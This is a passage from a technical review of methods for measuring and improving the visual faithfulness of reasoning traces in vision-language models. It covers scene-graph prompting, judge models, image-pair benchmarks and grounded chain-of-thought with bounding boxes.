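The evaluation is also partly circular. Uppaal and colleagues chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet because its verdicts matched labels from Claude Sonnet 4, with an F1 score of 97.8 on unfaithful steps, compared with 30.8 for ThinkLite-VL when prompted to check itself. They then used Claude Sonnet 4 to measure the improvement. A false step that both Claude models miss would stay in the trace and not be counted in the UPR.

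Of 5,532 flagged steps, 2,096 passed on the first rewrite, 1,219 passed on the second or third, and 2,217 (40%) never passed. This is probably because the model can't see the detail properly, in which case asking it to look again won't help.

### Judging traces against scene graphs

A judge that looks at the image can misread it too. *SpatialChain* (Sousa, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) gives its judge a scene graph instead. The questions come from GQA, whose photographs have scene graphs based on human annotation, and each question requires at least one spatial relation. Claude Haiku 4.5 received the question with the scene graph and wrote a reasoning trace as if it were looking at the photograph. Traces with the right final answer became reference chains, 28,350 for training and 899 for testing. The filter checks only the answer, so a reference chain can still contain a false step.

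One question asks whether any kittens are to the right of a piece of bread that is to the right of a knife. The reference chain goes from the knife to the bread to some birds beside it, and ends with the answer that there are no kittens. InternVL3.5-8B also answered correctly, but its trace included digressions about outdoor dining and a possible waterfront in the background.

The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each trace from 0 to 1 for faithfulness. A score of 1 means the reasoning is based on the spatial evidence, 0.5 means it is mostly grounded but has weak or missing support, and 0 means it is hallucinated or contradicts the evidence. The shortcut rate is the share of correct answers whose traces score 0.5 or less. A second judge, GPT-5.6, repeated the scoring. All figures are percentages.

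| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy on "yes" questions | Accuracy on "no" questions | Shortcut rate (Claude judge) | Shortcut rate (GPT judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 85.0 | 92.8 | 71.7 | 22.2 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, fine-tuned | 82.2 | 91.3 | 66.6 | 19.4 | 39.6 |
| GLM-4.1-9B | 81.3 | 80.4 | 83.0 | 45.3 | 59.5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 81.3 | 87.3 | 71.1 | 58.0 | 69.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.9 | 87.6 | 66.6 | 39.0 | 54.6 |
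| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.3 | 86.6 | 66.9 | 47.3 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.9 | 80.6 | 76.0 | 26.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 78.4 | 77.7 | 79.6 | 26.4 | 57.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.2 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 24.6 | 37.3 |

Four models are at least 79% accurate but have shortcut rates of at least 39%. GPT-5.4, the least accurate model, has one of the lowest shortcut rates.

"Shortcut" is a strong word for what the judge measured. Lowering the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces GLM-4.1-9B's shortcut rate from 45.3% to 0.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 39.0% to 0.9%. Only the two InternVL models stay above 3%. Most of the flagged traces therefore scored about 0.5, which means mostly grounded under the rubric.

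Sousa and colleagues defend the cutoff by noting that many of these traces merely restate the question. In response to a question about whether there is a teddy bear to the right of some hanging bears, the whole trace is that question turned into a statement. Human annotators gave it an average of 0.30. Such a trace is uninformative but not false, and the model may have analyzed the image carefully but written little. InternVL3.5-4B is a clearer case, since 29.5% of its correct answers came with traces that scored 0.3 or lower.

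To validate the judge, six annotators scored 198 traces, 22 from each model, with two annotators per trace. For faithfulness, the rank correlation was 0.49 between the judge and an individual annotator, and 0.44 between two annotators. The judge therefore agreed with annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, which was only moderately.

In 56 cases the judge scored a trace low and the annotators scored it high. These traces were as long as those the judge scored high but mentioned fewer spatial relations, 7.7 on average compared with 10.4. The annotators used the photograph while the judge used a scene graph, and the judge apparently marked traces down for leaving out relations that the graph lists. A judge like this could give traces in a fact schema higher scores for their form alone.

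GPT-5.6 was stricter throughout but ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.88. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than any single rate.

### Fine-tuning on the reference chains

Sousa and colleagues also trained two models to write the reference chain before the answer. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 6.2 points in accuracy, and its shortcut rate fell from 26% to 22%. Under the GPT judge, the rate fell more, from 59% to 47%.

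But the gap between the model's accuracy on "yes" and "no" questions grew from 4.6 to 21.0 points. Sousa and colleagues interpret a large gap as a sign that a model relies on language priors, because questions like "Is there an X?" tend to have the answer "yes". On that reading, training made the traces look more faithful but made the answers depend more on how such questions are usually answered.

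The bias towards "yes" also inflates the gain, because "yes" is the right answer to 63% of the test questions. Giving "yes" and "no" questions equal weight cuts the 8B model's gain to about 4 points. The 4B model's gain falls from 3.8 points to 0.3 because its accuracy on "no" questions dropped by 13 points.

The 4B model also got worse on other spatial tests, falling from 45.3% to 38.0% on ERQA, which tests reasoning for robotics, and from 79.1% to 75.7% on EmbSpatial-Bench. After training, every output began with "Looking at", and traces on ERQA shrank to 15% of their former length. Most of the ERQA loss appeared within the first 63 training steps, or about 750 examples. This supports the paper's explanation that the model had picked up a style and applied it where it didn't fit. But the losses on EmbSpatial-Bench were largest for judging which object is nearest or farthest, which the training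 data barely covers, so style may not fully explain the losses. Sousa and colleagues suggest mixing in other training data as a remedy, but leave this to future work.

The fine-tuning results also show why word overlap is a poor measure of faithfulness. ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a trace shares with the reference, rose from 0.43 to 0.65 for the 8B model. But fine-tuning had taught the model to write like Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote the references, and a true trace in different words would score lower.

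Sousa and colleagues acknowledge this and say that none of their conclusions about faithfulness rest on overlap. However, they use overlap in their finding that trace quality predicts a correct answer in seven of nine models. For GPT-5.4, one of the seven, overlap differed by just 0.004 between right and wrong answers.

### Image pairs with known differences

Another approach is to build the correct facts into the images. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) recoloured, removed or moved objects in photographs and had people check the results. A model sees both versions and describes what changed. General knowledge is little help because, for example, knowing what is usually on a breakfast table doesn't reveal which mug was removed. The benchmark has 3,000 image pairs, 1,000 of which contain two to five changes.

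On those 1,000 pairs, the model first says how many differences it sees. For a reported number n and a true number m, its score, called difference sensitivity, is

DS = max(0, 1 − |n − m| / m).

The next prompt gives the number of differences, n, and instructs the model to find them. GPT-4o then checks each description against the real edits. Difference reasoning faithfulness (DRF) is the share of descriptions that match a real edit.

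GLM-4.5V did best of the 12 models tested, with 92.5% on DS and 58.3% on DRF. GPT-4o scored 82.0% and 39.3%. A model can get the number of changes right without having seen them, so Lv and colleagues go too far in calling the gap between the two scores "seeing but lying". About 19% of the pairs contain two changes, 27.5% contain three and the rest four or five, so a model that always answered "three" would score at least 69% on DS. DRF is more informative because a specific change is much harder to guess. But the second prompt requires the model to stick to its earlier count, so a model that overcounted has to invent something to comply.

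Lv and colleagues distinguish two types of failure. In perceptual blindness, the model pays almost no attention to the changed region and guesses. In perception-reasoning dissociation, it attends to the right region but describes the wrong change, for example by reporting a change of colour as a change of position. Some cases of the second type may be ordinary misreadings rather than failures of reporting, because a model can attend to a region without reading it correctly.

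In a consistency test on the 2,000 pairs with one change, the model answers "Are the two pictures the same?" and, separately, "Are the two pictures different?" As the changes became harder to spot, GPT-4o's rate of contradictory answers rose from 5.0% to 22.8%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 16.5% to 37.5%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate fell from 23.0% to 12.2%, but only because the model increasingly missed the change and called the pictures identical.

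### Step grounding and performance on new material

If hallucinated steps reflect a habit of guessing, models that produce many of them should do worse when familiar patterns no longer hold. Rahman and colleagues tested this with eight models on short videos, indoor navigation and household tasks. They extracted the claims from each step with a parser, then checked the video for each claim using software for detecting objects, tracking them and recognising actions, without a judge model. Two annotators agreed with the resulting labels on 86% of 120 steps.

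Models with a higher SGR lost less accuracy on unfamiliar material. On the short videos, GPT-4o had an SGR of 71.8% and lost 5.9 points, while CLIP-ViL, a much smaller and older model, had an SGR of 48.2% and lost 13.6. Across all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the correlation was 0.83.

Because the prompt asks for structured steps, the SGR might measure how well a model follows instructions. Rahman and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they asked only for short records of belief at key moments, without explanation. The SGR still had a correlation of 0.78 with performance on new material, but this prompt also requires a structure, so models that follow instructions well would still have an advantage. In the second and better test, they used only the prompt "Answer the question" on 200 video samples and scored whatever reasoning appeared. The models ranked in exactly the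 same order as before, so instruction following is an unlikely explanation for the ranking, at least on this one benchmark.

General ability is harder to rule out. On each of the three benchmarks, ordinary accuracy and SGR rank the eight models in the same order. Rahman and colleagues report a remaining correlation of 0.68 after controlling for accuracy, but eight models are too few to separate two measures that are so closely correlated. They call the relationship a "behavioral law", which is too strong. The correlation is promising, but it comes from models that are now old, and it doesn't show that making a model's steps more accurate would make the model more robust.

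They also checked the software by introducing errors into GPT-4V's traces, reversing directions, swapping objects and changing the order of events. The SGR fell from 68.3% to 29.4%, so the software does respond to content, but it still accepted more than a quarter of the claims in the altered traces.

### Judges that overlook the image

A judge model can make the same kind of mistake it is supposed to catch. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) had VLMs evaluate answers to questions about images, with and without the image. Adding the image improved their accuracy by less than 3% on one benchmark and less than 5% on another. The judges tended to prefer the answer that sounded more informative, even when the image contradicted it. Making the answers equally long reduced this bias in Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, but most of it remained.

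These judges compared whole answers, and a prompt that asks about one sentence at a time may keep a judge more focused on the image. Still, a judge could be lenient toward a trace full of attributes and coordinates because it looks informative. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) includes tests for such problems. It replaces the image with a black or unrelated one, which should change the verdict, and adds redundant detail to see whether the score goes up.

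*A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) uses a more controlled design. It changes one visual fact in a trace, such as a count or a colour, and adjusts the rest of the text so that only the image can reveal the error. It also edits the image to make the false claim true, which should reverse the verdict of a judge that relies on the image. As the title indicates, a judge that fails such a test has not necessarily ignored the image, since it may have used the image but failed to make out the detail.

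Strong models also struggle to check reasoning written to mislead them. *MM-CoT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models an image and four short chains of events. One was correct, and each of the others either contradicted the image or contained a faulty inference. On the multi-step image questions, people chose correctly 79.8% of the time, while the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, did so 47.8% of the time. Uppaal and colleagues use the same model as their judge. It agreed with their annotators much more than this result would suggest, perhaps because the errors in ordinary traces are less subtle than ones designed to deceive. As models improve, their remaining errors may become more like the designed ones.

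### Missing facts and unused traces

It is easy to lower the rate of false steps by writing less or by adding obvious truths. The trace "There is a blue plate, so the answer is two" has a UPR of zero, although it leaves out every mug. If one of two perception steps is false, adding eight true ones about the table and the plate lowers the UPR from 50% to 10%.

Omissions can also be the larger problem. In the image pairs that Lv and colleagues edited, GPT-4o was right 94.4% of the time when it reported that an object had been removed, but it found only 32.1% of the removals. A measure based only on what the model wrote would rate this performance as excellent. Sousa and colleagues partly address the problem with a separate score for whether the trace covers the steps needed to justify the answer. Completeness is easier to judge with a scene graph, which lists what the trace could have mentioned.

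None of these rates measures causal faithfulness, since a model that has already chosen its answer can still list the mugs correctly. Checking that the answer agrees with the places the trace points to wouldn't rule this out either. The repair experiments come closer to measuring causal faithfulness, because the model continues from the corrected sentence and its accuracy often changes, but the correction also gives it information from a stronger model. Direct evidence requires an intervention, as in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026).

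## Writing down the facts before reasoning

The simplest way to get a fact schema into a reasoning trace is to prompt the model for one. In the two-pass method, a VLM first fills in a structured description of the image, then answers using the question, the image and its own description. This takes two prompts and no training.

### Compositional Chain-of-Thought

Mitra, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models*, introduced the best-known version. VLMs of the time often recognised the objects in a picture but not how they were related. The first prompt therefore contains the image, the question and an instruction to write a scene graph in JSON, a common text format for structured data. For the mug photograph, the result might be:

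```
{"objects": ["mug 1", "mug 2", "mug 3", "plate"],
 "attributes": {"mug 1": "red", "mug 2": "red", "mug 3": "red", "plate": "blue"},
 "relationships": ["mug 1 left of plate", "mug 2 left of plate", "mug 3 right of plate"]}
```

The second prompt contains the image, this graph, a sentence telling the model to use both as context, and the question again. With I for the image, q for the question and s for the scene-graph instruction, the model samples a graph S and then an answer a:

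S ~ P(S | I, q, s), then a ~ P(a | I, S, q).

The first pass includes the question because a description of a photograph could go on indefinitely. Without the question, the model might describe the grain of the table and leave out the mugs. The second pass includes the image because any graph omits most of what the picture shows. But with the image available, the model can ignore the graph.

Mitra and colleagues tested four models, comparing the graphs with direct answers and with free-form reasoning ("Let's think step by step"). The table shows scores on two of their benchmarks, in per cent. SEED-Bench has multiple-choice questions about many aspects of images. Winoground has 400 sets of two pictures and two captions that differ by a swap, such as "a bottle in water" and "water in a bottle". A model gets credit for a set only if it matches both pairs.

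| Model | SEED-Bench, direct | SEED-Bench, free-form | SEED-Bench, scene graph | Winoground, direct | Winoground, free-form | Winoground, scene graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-13B | 48.2 | 37.6 | 56.9 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 11.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.2 | 66.7 | 69.7 | 17.3 | 19.8 | 22.3 |
| Sphinx | 71.6 | 70.3 | 74.2 | 16.3 | 21.5 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4V | 69.1 | 72.5 | 74.0 | 33.5 | 41.0 | 43.3 |

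On SEED-Bench, scene graphs helped all four models, while free-form reasoning hurt three of them. On Winoground, much of the gain comes from reasoning in text, with or without a graph. GPT-4V gained 9.8 points with a scene graph and 7.5 with free-form reasoning, and the 2.3-point difference is about nine of the 400 sets.

All four models are long out of date, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. The ablations, in which Mitra and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time, are still useful because they suggest where the gain came from. The ablation figures are for LLaVA-1.5-13B on seven of the nine SEED-Bench categories.

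| Input to the second pass, besides the question | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Image and scene graph | 72.1 |
| Image and caption | 70.7 |
| Image and scene graph with box coordinates | 70.5 |
| Image only | 69.9 |
| Image and an unrelated scene graph | 66.5 |
| Scene graph only | 46.0 |

A plain caption gave 0.8 of the 2.2 points that the graph gave, so the structure seems to have added something beyond description. Asking for box coordinates removed most of the benefit. The graph alone was a poor substitute for the image, and an unrelated graph cost only 3.4 points compared with no graph. LLaVA evidently took most of its answers from the image. (The prompt told it to use the unrelated graph only as a framework, so this is a milder test than slipping in a false graph unannounced.)

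The two missing categories are counting and reading text, which Mitra and colleagues did not regard as visual reasoning. In their supplement, LLaVA's counting score fell from 61.3% to 59.3% with a scene graph, while InstructBLIP's rose from 29.7% to 34.2%. The method therefore has not clearly helped with questions like the one about the mugs. It also lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on GQA, whose questions are about the objects, attributes and relations that a graph records. Mitra and colleagues attribute this drop to the models' earlier training on the same images.

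### Other schemas

The JSON graph has fixed headings, but the model can write anything under them. *MM-CondChain* (2026), a benchmark from Alibaba, restricts each fact to a key with a typed value, such as a colour with the value "red" or a count with the value 2. Python code can then test a condition like `color == "red" and count == 2` without interpreting any prose.

*MM-CondChain* uses these facts to build its benchmark, and the models under test never fill them in. Gemini-3-Pro extracted the facts from each image and wrote pairs of conditions, and the code confirmed that one of each pair was true of the facts and the other false. The tested models received chains of these conditions in ordinary language. In half the chains one condition is false, and the model should stop there. On photographs, GPT-4o chose correctly 83.9% of the time when every condition held and 12.8% of the time when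 one did not. The best model at the time, Gemini-3-Pro, averaged 53.3 on a score that combines both cases. Models seem inclined to answer as if whatever a condition describes is there. Having them first write down details such as colour as typed facts might counter this, but *MM-CondChain* did not test that.

Other templates specify what kind of statement the model should write but not its form. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) designed one for social questions in *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (COCOT)*. In the perception stage, the model may describe only what is directly observable, such as actions, objects and postures. In the situation stage, it works out what is going on between the people, and in the norm stage, it applies social conventions to choose an answer. One picture shows someone drinking while another person talks to them, and the drinker is asked, "are you planning to set a world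 record for longest time without speaking?" The model records the drinking and the talking in the perception stage, infers an attempted conversation in the situation stage, and in the norm stage interprets the question as a joking request to say something.

On VAGUE, a test of such ambiguous remarks, this template beat direct answering on all nine models, by 1.8 to 14.4 points. On MoMentS, which asks what people in videos think or feel, it helped six of the nine. For GPT-4o on VAGUE, accuracy rose from 61.6% with no stages to 63.5% with perception, 65.5% with situation added and 67.4% with all three. On MoMentS, perception alone lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 68.5%, and adding the situation stage lowered it to 66.4%, but the full template reached 72.3%. MoMentS has only 325 samples, so two points is only about seven questions. Still, stating what is visible was not enough for these questions,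 and much of the gain may come from the stages that fit the social task.

Park and colleagues also had crowd workers compare 100 pairs of traces. The workers preferred the staged version in 61.8% of judgements. On a five-point scale, they rated it 0.48 points higher for logical coherence but only 0.23 points higher for faithfulness, so they may have preferred it because labelled stages are easier to follow. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the template does not eliminate hallucination or guarantee that a trace reflects the model's actual reasoning.

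A model can also learn such a division through training. *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Huang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) presents AVR, a system built on Qwen3-VL that puts perception, reasoning and the answer inside separate tags. It can omit the reasoning, or both the reasoning and the perception. For the mugs, it might list the objects and answer "two" without a reasoning section. When Huang and colleagues removed this perception-only option from their 2B model, so that it had to answer directly or write everything out, accuracy fell by 1% to 5%. The loss was largest on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, which suggests that writing down what is visible can help even when there is little to infer.

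*ReaGEN* (Tian, Singamsetti and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in adapting the structure to the question. The system has a library of 14 stages, each with its own prompt, and a final answering step. One stage extracts measurable facts, and others define variables, infer spatial relations or do arithmetic. For every question, a small network with 18 million parameters chooses the stages and their order. The VLM then runs them one by one, with the image and all earlier outputs in its context. A chain for the mugs might consist of visual observation, fact extraction and quantitative reasoning.

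The small network learned from chains of stages found by an automated search. In the search, a teacher model revised the list of stages until the VLM answered correctly or the search budget ran out. The retained chains averaged 1.9 to 3.1 stages, depending on the benchmark. On part of MathVision, a set of visual mathematics problems, *ReaGEN* raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B from 29.9% to 47.4% and that of the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 16.7% to 21.9%. These gains may not come only from the stages, because the baseline was direct answering and the system can take a majority vote over several runs.

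Tian and colleagues also deleted stages from chains that had led to correct answers. Removing the stage ranked highest by their attention-based measure reduced accuracy from 100% to 47.9%, while removing the lowest-ranked stage reduced it to 72.5%. Some loss was inevitable because the sample included only correct answers, but the difference between the two figures suggests that some stages affect accuracy more than others.

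### Tests by other researchers

Several groups have since used scene-graph prompting as a point of comparison. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues, 2025) did so without proposing a rival prompting method. Its 5,095 multiple-choice questions are about what people in culturally varied photographs feel, believe or intend. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions and human annotators reviewed them. The table gives the percentage accuracy of ten models, from oldest to newest.

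| Model | Direct | Free-form | Scene graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 25.7 | 64.8 | 47.3 |
| IDEFICS-9B | 21.0 | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 57.5 | 42.1 | 62.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 43.3 | 50.8 | 45.0 |
| LLaVA-Next-7B | 71.3 | 60.9 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.8 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 15.8 | 41.2 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 93.9 | 39.2 | 92.4 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 93.3 | 93.6 | 92.9 |
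| InternVL3.5-8B | 88.2 | 31.9 | 91.6 |

Scene graphs scored higher than direct answering on seven models and 0.4 to 1.5 points lower on three of the newer ones. Some of the biggest gains probably have little to do with vision. Llama-3.2 scored 15.8% when it answered directly, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many of its answers may not have been in a usable form.

The free-form column is also misleading for the two models whose scores appear to collapse. Al Nazi and colleagues capped outputs at 256 tokens, and Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 often reached the limit before answering. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, they scored 90.7% and 92.0% using free-form reasoning. Scene graphs then scored 1.7 points higher than free-form reasoning on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.4 points lower on InternVL3.5.

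These questions also don't depend much on the pictures. Without any image, Qwen2.5-VL still answered between 90% and 95% correctly, depending on the source of the photographs. Al Nazi and colleagues think it picked the most socially agreeable option. A better description of the image can't raise these scores much, so the study is weak evidence for or against grounding.

Park and colleagues found much worse results for scene graphs. On VAGUE, the graphs lowered the accuracy of all nine models, by 3.7 to 13.1 points. On MoMentS, the effect was small for most models, with a gain of 3.7 points for Gemini-3.0-Flash and a loss of 8.1 for Qwen2-VL-7B. When they gave GPT-4o unsafe instructions paired with harmless images, it failed to refuse 46.4% of the time with a scene graph, 28.3% with free-form reasoning and 14.9% with the three-stage template. A scene graph lists objects and relations, so it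 has no obvious place to record that a remark is a joke or a request is dangerous.

Tu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Low-Quality Reasoning in MLLMs*, tested scene graphs on more ordinary visual tasks, using eight benchmarks and four models. Averaged over the benchmarks, scene graphs scored below direct answering on every model, by 0.2 to 3.9 points. On HallusionBench, which tests for hallucination and visual illusion, they raised the scores of three of the four models, with LLaVA-1.5-7B gaining 5.3 points. But all four models scored lower with them on V*, a test of visual search. Writing down the main objects may prevent some hallucinations without helping a model find a small detail.

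Both groups were promoting their own methods and may have put less care into the competing prompts. But direct answering, which neither group was promoting, also beat scene graphs in most of their comparisons.

### Effects on trace length

In practice, scene graphs have tended to make outputs longer, although a fact table for the mugs is shorter than the rambling trace about the café. The next table gives average accuracy and average tokens per question from Tu and colleagues' tests. The last column shows their own method, SDR-MCoT.

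| Model | Direct | Free-form | Scene graph | SDR-MCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0%, 36 tokens | 57.3%, 172 tokens | 57.3%, 920 tokens | 63.7%, 68 tokens |
| InternVL3-8B | 70.3%, 65 tokens | 65.9%, 224 tokens | 66.4%, 1,078 tokens | 72.9%, 100 tokens |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 43.5%, 12 tokens | 42.8%, 105 tokens | 43.2%, 1,112 tokens | 45.8%, 59 tokens |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 46.4%, 24 tokens | 44.2%, 114 tokens | 46.2%, 1,012 tokens | 48.6%, 64 tokens |

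Scene-graph prompting used roughly five to eleven times as many tokens as free-form reasoning, for about the same accuracy. Tu and colleagues attribute this to graphs that describe everything, relevant or not. A tighter limit on graph length might have helped, since Mitra and colleagues had found that graphs of 256 tokens worked best. In their tests, however, LLaVA scored only 0.6 points lower with graphs of 1,024 tokens.

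Tu and colleagues report that SDR-MCoT improves Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy by over 6% with about 60% fewer tokens than free-form reasoning. Compared with direct answering, the gain is 4.7 points and the output is nearly twice as long. SDR-MCoT has no fact schema. It measures the model's uncertainty about the first token of a direct answer, and only when that uncertainty is high does the model reason in free text, with its attention to relevant parts of the image strengthened. On three benchmarks, skipping the reasoning on easy questions cut the average output from 213 tokens to 74, while the attention step alone left it at 217. The savings therefore come from reasoning less often and are not evidence that structure shortens a reasoning trace.

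Yue, Wu and Zhao (2026), in *MARS*, took a similar approach, training a model to skip steps according to difficulty. Its traces became 90.2% shorter, and its accuracy rose by 0.54%.

In Huang and colleagues' results, training on tagged formats lengthened short answers and shortened long ones, while learning when to omit sections shortened both. On OCRBench, the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-4B wrote 45 tokens per question. It wrote 158 after supervised fine-tuning on the tagged formats, and 59 after reinforcement learning that favoured the shortest adequate format. On MathVista, where answers were already long, the same steps reduced the count from 878 tokens to 693 and then 489. AVR's headline saving of 50% to 90% is relative to "thinking" versions of the same models, which wrote 477 tokens on OCRBench and 1,724 on MathVista. Among the variants compared on the 2B model, the one that always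 wrote every section used the most tokens.

### A missing mug, a wrong relation and a crowded graph

A scene graph can fail even when the model follows the instructions. If the first pass lists only one of the two mugs to the left of the plate, a model that counts from the graph will answer "one", even though every entry is true. The graph doesn't show that a mug is missing, so nothing prompts the model to look for it later.

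If the graph instead places the third mug to the left of the plate, the second pass repeats the error and answers "three". Such errors are likely to be common in weaker models. LLaVA-1.5-13B answered only 54.5% of SEED-Bench's questions about spatial relations correctly with scene graphs, up from 51.5% without them.

A graph can also contain too much. If the model lists the table legs, the wall and the shadows first, it may reach its token limit before it gets to the mugs. Including the question in the first prompt reduces this risk, but a question about the colour of the spoon may lead the model to add a spoon that isn't in the image. The second pass can then treat that entry as evidence that the spoon exists.

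How much such errors matter depends on how often the second pass overrules the graph. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability a after an accurate graph, b after a faulty one and d without a graph, and that a fraction p of its graphs are accurate. Its accuracy with the two-pass method is pa + (1 − p)b, which exceeds d only if

p > (d − b) / (a − b).

Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly when its graph is accurate (a = 0.95) and 30% when it is not (b = 0.30). If the model gets 60% right without a graph, adding graphs helps once more than 46% of them are accurate, but that threshold rises to 97% if it gets 93% right without one. This may partly explain why the strongest models in Al Nazi and colleagues' table gained so little.

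The model still has the image in the second pass, so it could in principle notice that the mug is missing from the graph. But Mitra and colleagues prompt it to use the graph as context, without asking it to check the graph. The errors of the two passes are also unlikely to be independent. If two independent observers each overlook a mug 20% of the time, both overlook it only 4% of the time. One model that processes the image twice, with the same vision encoder and the same tendencies, may overlook it both times in nearly 20% of cases.

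Adding a checking stage does not remove this problem if the same model runs it. *ReaGEN*'s library includes one stage that checks the reasoning for consistency and another that compares visual, textual and numerical evidence. The same VLM runs both, and *ReaGEN*'s search seldom selected either. *MM-CondChain* has a separate verifier that must confirm each extracted fact against the image, but Gemini-3-Pro does both the extraction and the verification. If it misreads a colour during extraction, it could misread it again for the same reason during verification.

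## Tying each step to a place in the image

A scene graph can list "mug 2" without showing which object in the photograph that is. Coordinates remove the ambiguity. But in tests by Mitra and colleagues, whose model was poor at locating objects, adding coordinates cancelled most of the benefit of scene graphs. Several groups have since trained VLMs to write coordinates as they reason. Some report large gains in accuracy, but the most controlled comparison found gains only in counting.

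### Boxes, points and overlap

In *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, Zhang and colleagues have the model write a short phrase followed by a location, both inside a tag. For the mug photograph, the phrase "red mugs left of the plate" would come with two boxes, [90, 420, 210, 580] and [250, 400, 370, 560], or with two points, such as [150, 500] and [310, 480]. Coordinates in a trace are ordinary text, so the model's design doesn't have to change. But standard training treats digits as unrelated symbols, so writing 499 instead of 500 counts as getting every digit wrong, even though the two positions are almost the same.

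The usual score for a box is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them.

The true box for the second mug is 120 units wide and 160 high, an area of 19,200. If the model's box is the right size but 20 units too far right and 20 too low, the overlap is 100 × 140 = 14,000. The two boxes together cover 19,200 + 19,200 − 14,000 = 24,400, so the IoU is 0.57. If both errors are 40 units, the IoU drops to 0.33. Many benchmarks accept a box when its IoU exceeds 0.5, so the box with 40-unit errors fails even though its centre is still on the mug. A box around the whole picture includes the mug but has an IoU of only 0.02.

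A point is correct if it lands on the object. Zhang and colleagues match each point to at most one object and calculate

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of objects matched, FP the number of surplus points and FN the number of objects missed. One point on the first mug and two on the second would score 4/5, or 0.8, because the extra point earns nothing.

Both scores measure location alone. A perfect box around a red mug doesn't make the phrase "blue mug" true.

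### Grounded Chain-of-Thought

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded Chain-of-Thought for Multimodal Large Language Models*, built a dataset of 24,022 questions about 5,033 images, with a box marking each object in the reasoning. They started from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with annotated objects and relations. They joined the objects in each photograph into a graph, sampled paths through it, and had a language model turn each path into a question. One question is about the colour of the plate in the hand of the woman beside the man. The reference trace gives the locations of the man, the woman and the plate in turn, then the answer, "white". A language model checked the training examples, and people checked the 994 test questions. Of these, 459 are about an attribute, 206 about whether a description is true, and 329 about what an object is.

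The main measure is answer-grounding consistency:

consistency = both correct / (both correct + only the answer correct + only the box correct).

Suppose a model gets both the answer and the box right on 50 of 100 questions, only the answer on 25, only the box on 15, and neither on 10. Its consistency is 50/90, or 56%, because questions with both wrong don't count.

Wu and colleagues tested 12 models from four families. They asked each model for only the answer and its box, in either order, because few existing models could write a full grounded trace without extra training. The table shows six of the models, with percentages averaged over the three question types.

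| Model | Answer first: answer / box / consistency | Box first: answer / box / consistency |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 70.6 / 12.7 / 13.1 | 68.3 / 10.8 / 11.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 75.7 / 16.5 / 15.8 | 72.8 / 16.2 / 15.1 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 67.0 / 47.2 / 42.2 | 61.4 / 59.8 / 48.3 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 65.2 / 40.1 / 35.4 | 58.9 / 47.6 / 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.1 / 64.3 / 56.8 | 52.0 / 72.6 / 46.9 |
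| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 74.8 / 39.6 / 39.0 | 9.6 / 75.4 / 9.7 |

All 12 models answered less accurately when they had to give the box first. Wu and colleagues also stress that larger models were not more consistent. However, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's drop to 9.6% probably happened because it often failed to answer in the expected format. It got only 23.3% of the true-or-false questions right, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

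Consistency also depends heavily on how accurate the answers and the boxes each are. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B's correct answers and correct boxes had been independent, its answer-first consistency would have been about 58% on attributes, 52% on true-or-false questions and 44% on naming objects. The actual scores were 60%, 52% and 59%. Correct answers and correct boxes were clearly correlated only when the task was to name an object, perhaps because it is hard for a model to name the right object without finding it.

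Wu and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5 from scratch, replacing part of its usual training data with an equal number of grounded examples. Consistency rose from 10.1% to 58.1%, box accuracy from 9.8% to 63.3% and answer accuracy from 70.0% to 74.5%, compared with the ordinary 7B model answering first. The 13B model improved by similar amounts. Most of the increase in consistency comes from better boxes, since the trained models' scores on attributes and true-or-false questions are again close to what we would expect if boxes and answers were independent. The cause of the gain in answer accuracy is less clear, because the comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same questions and answers without boxes.

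### Gains in a 4B model

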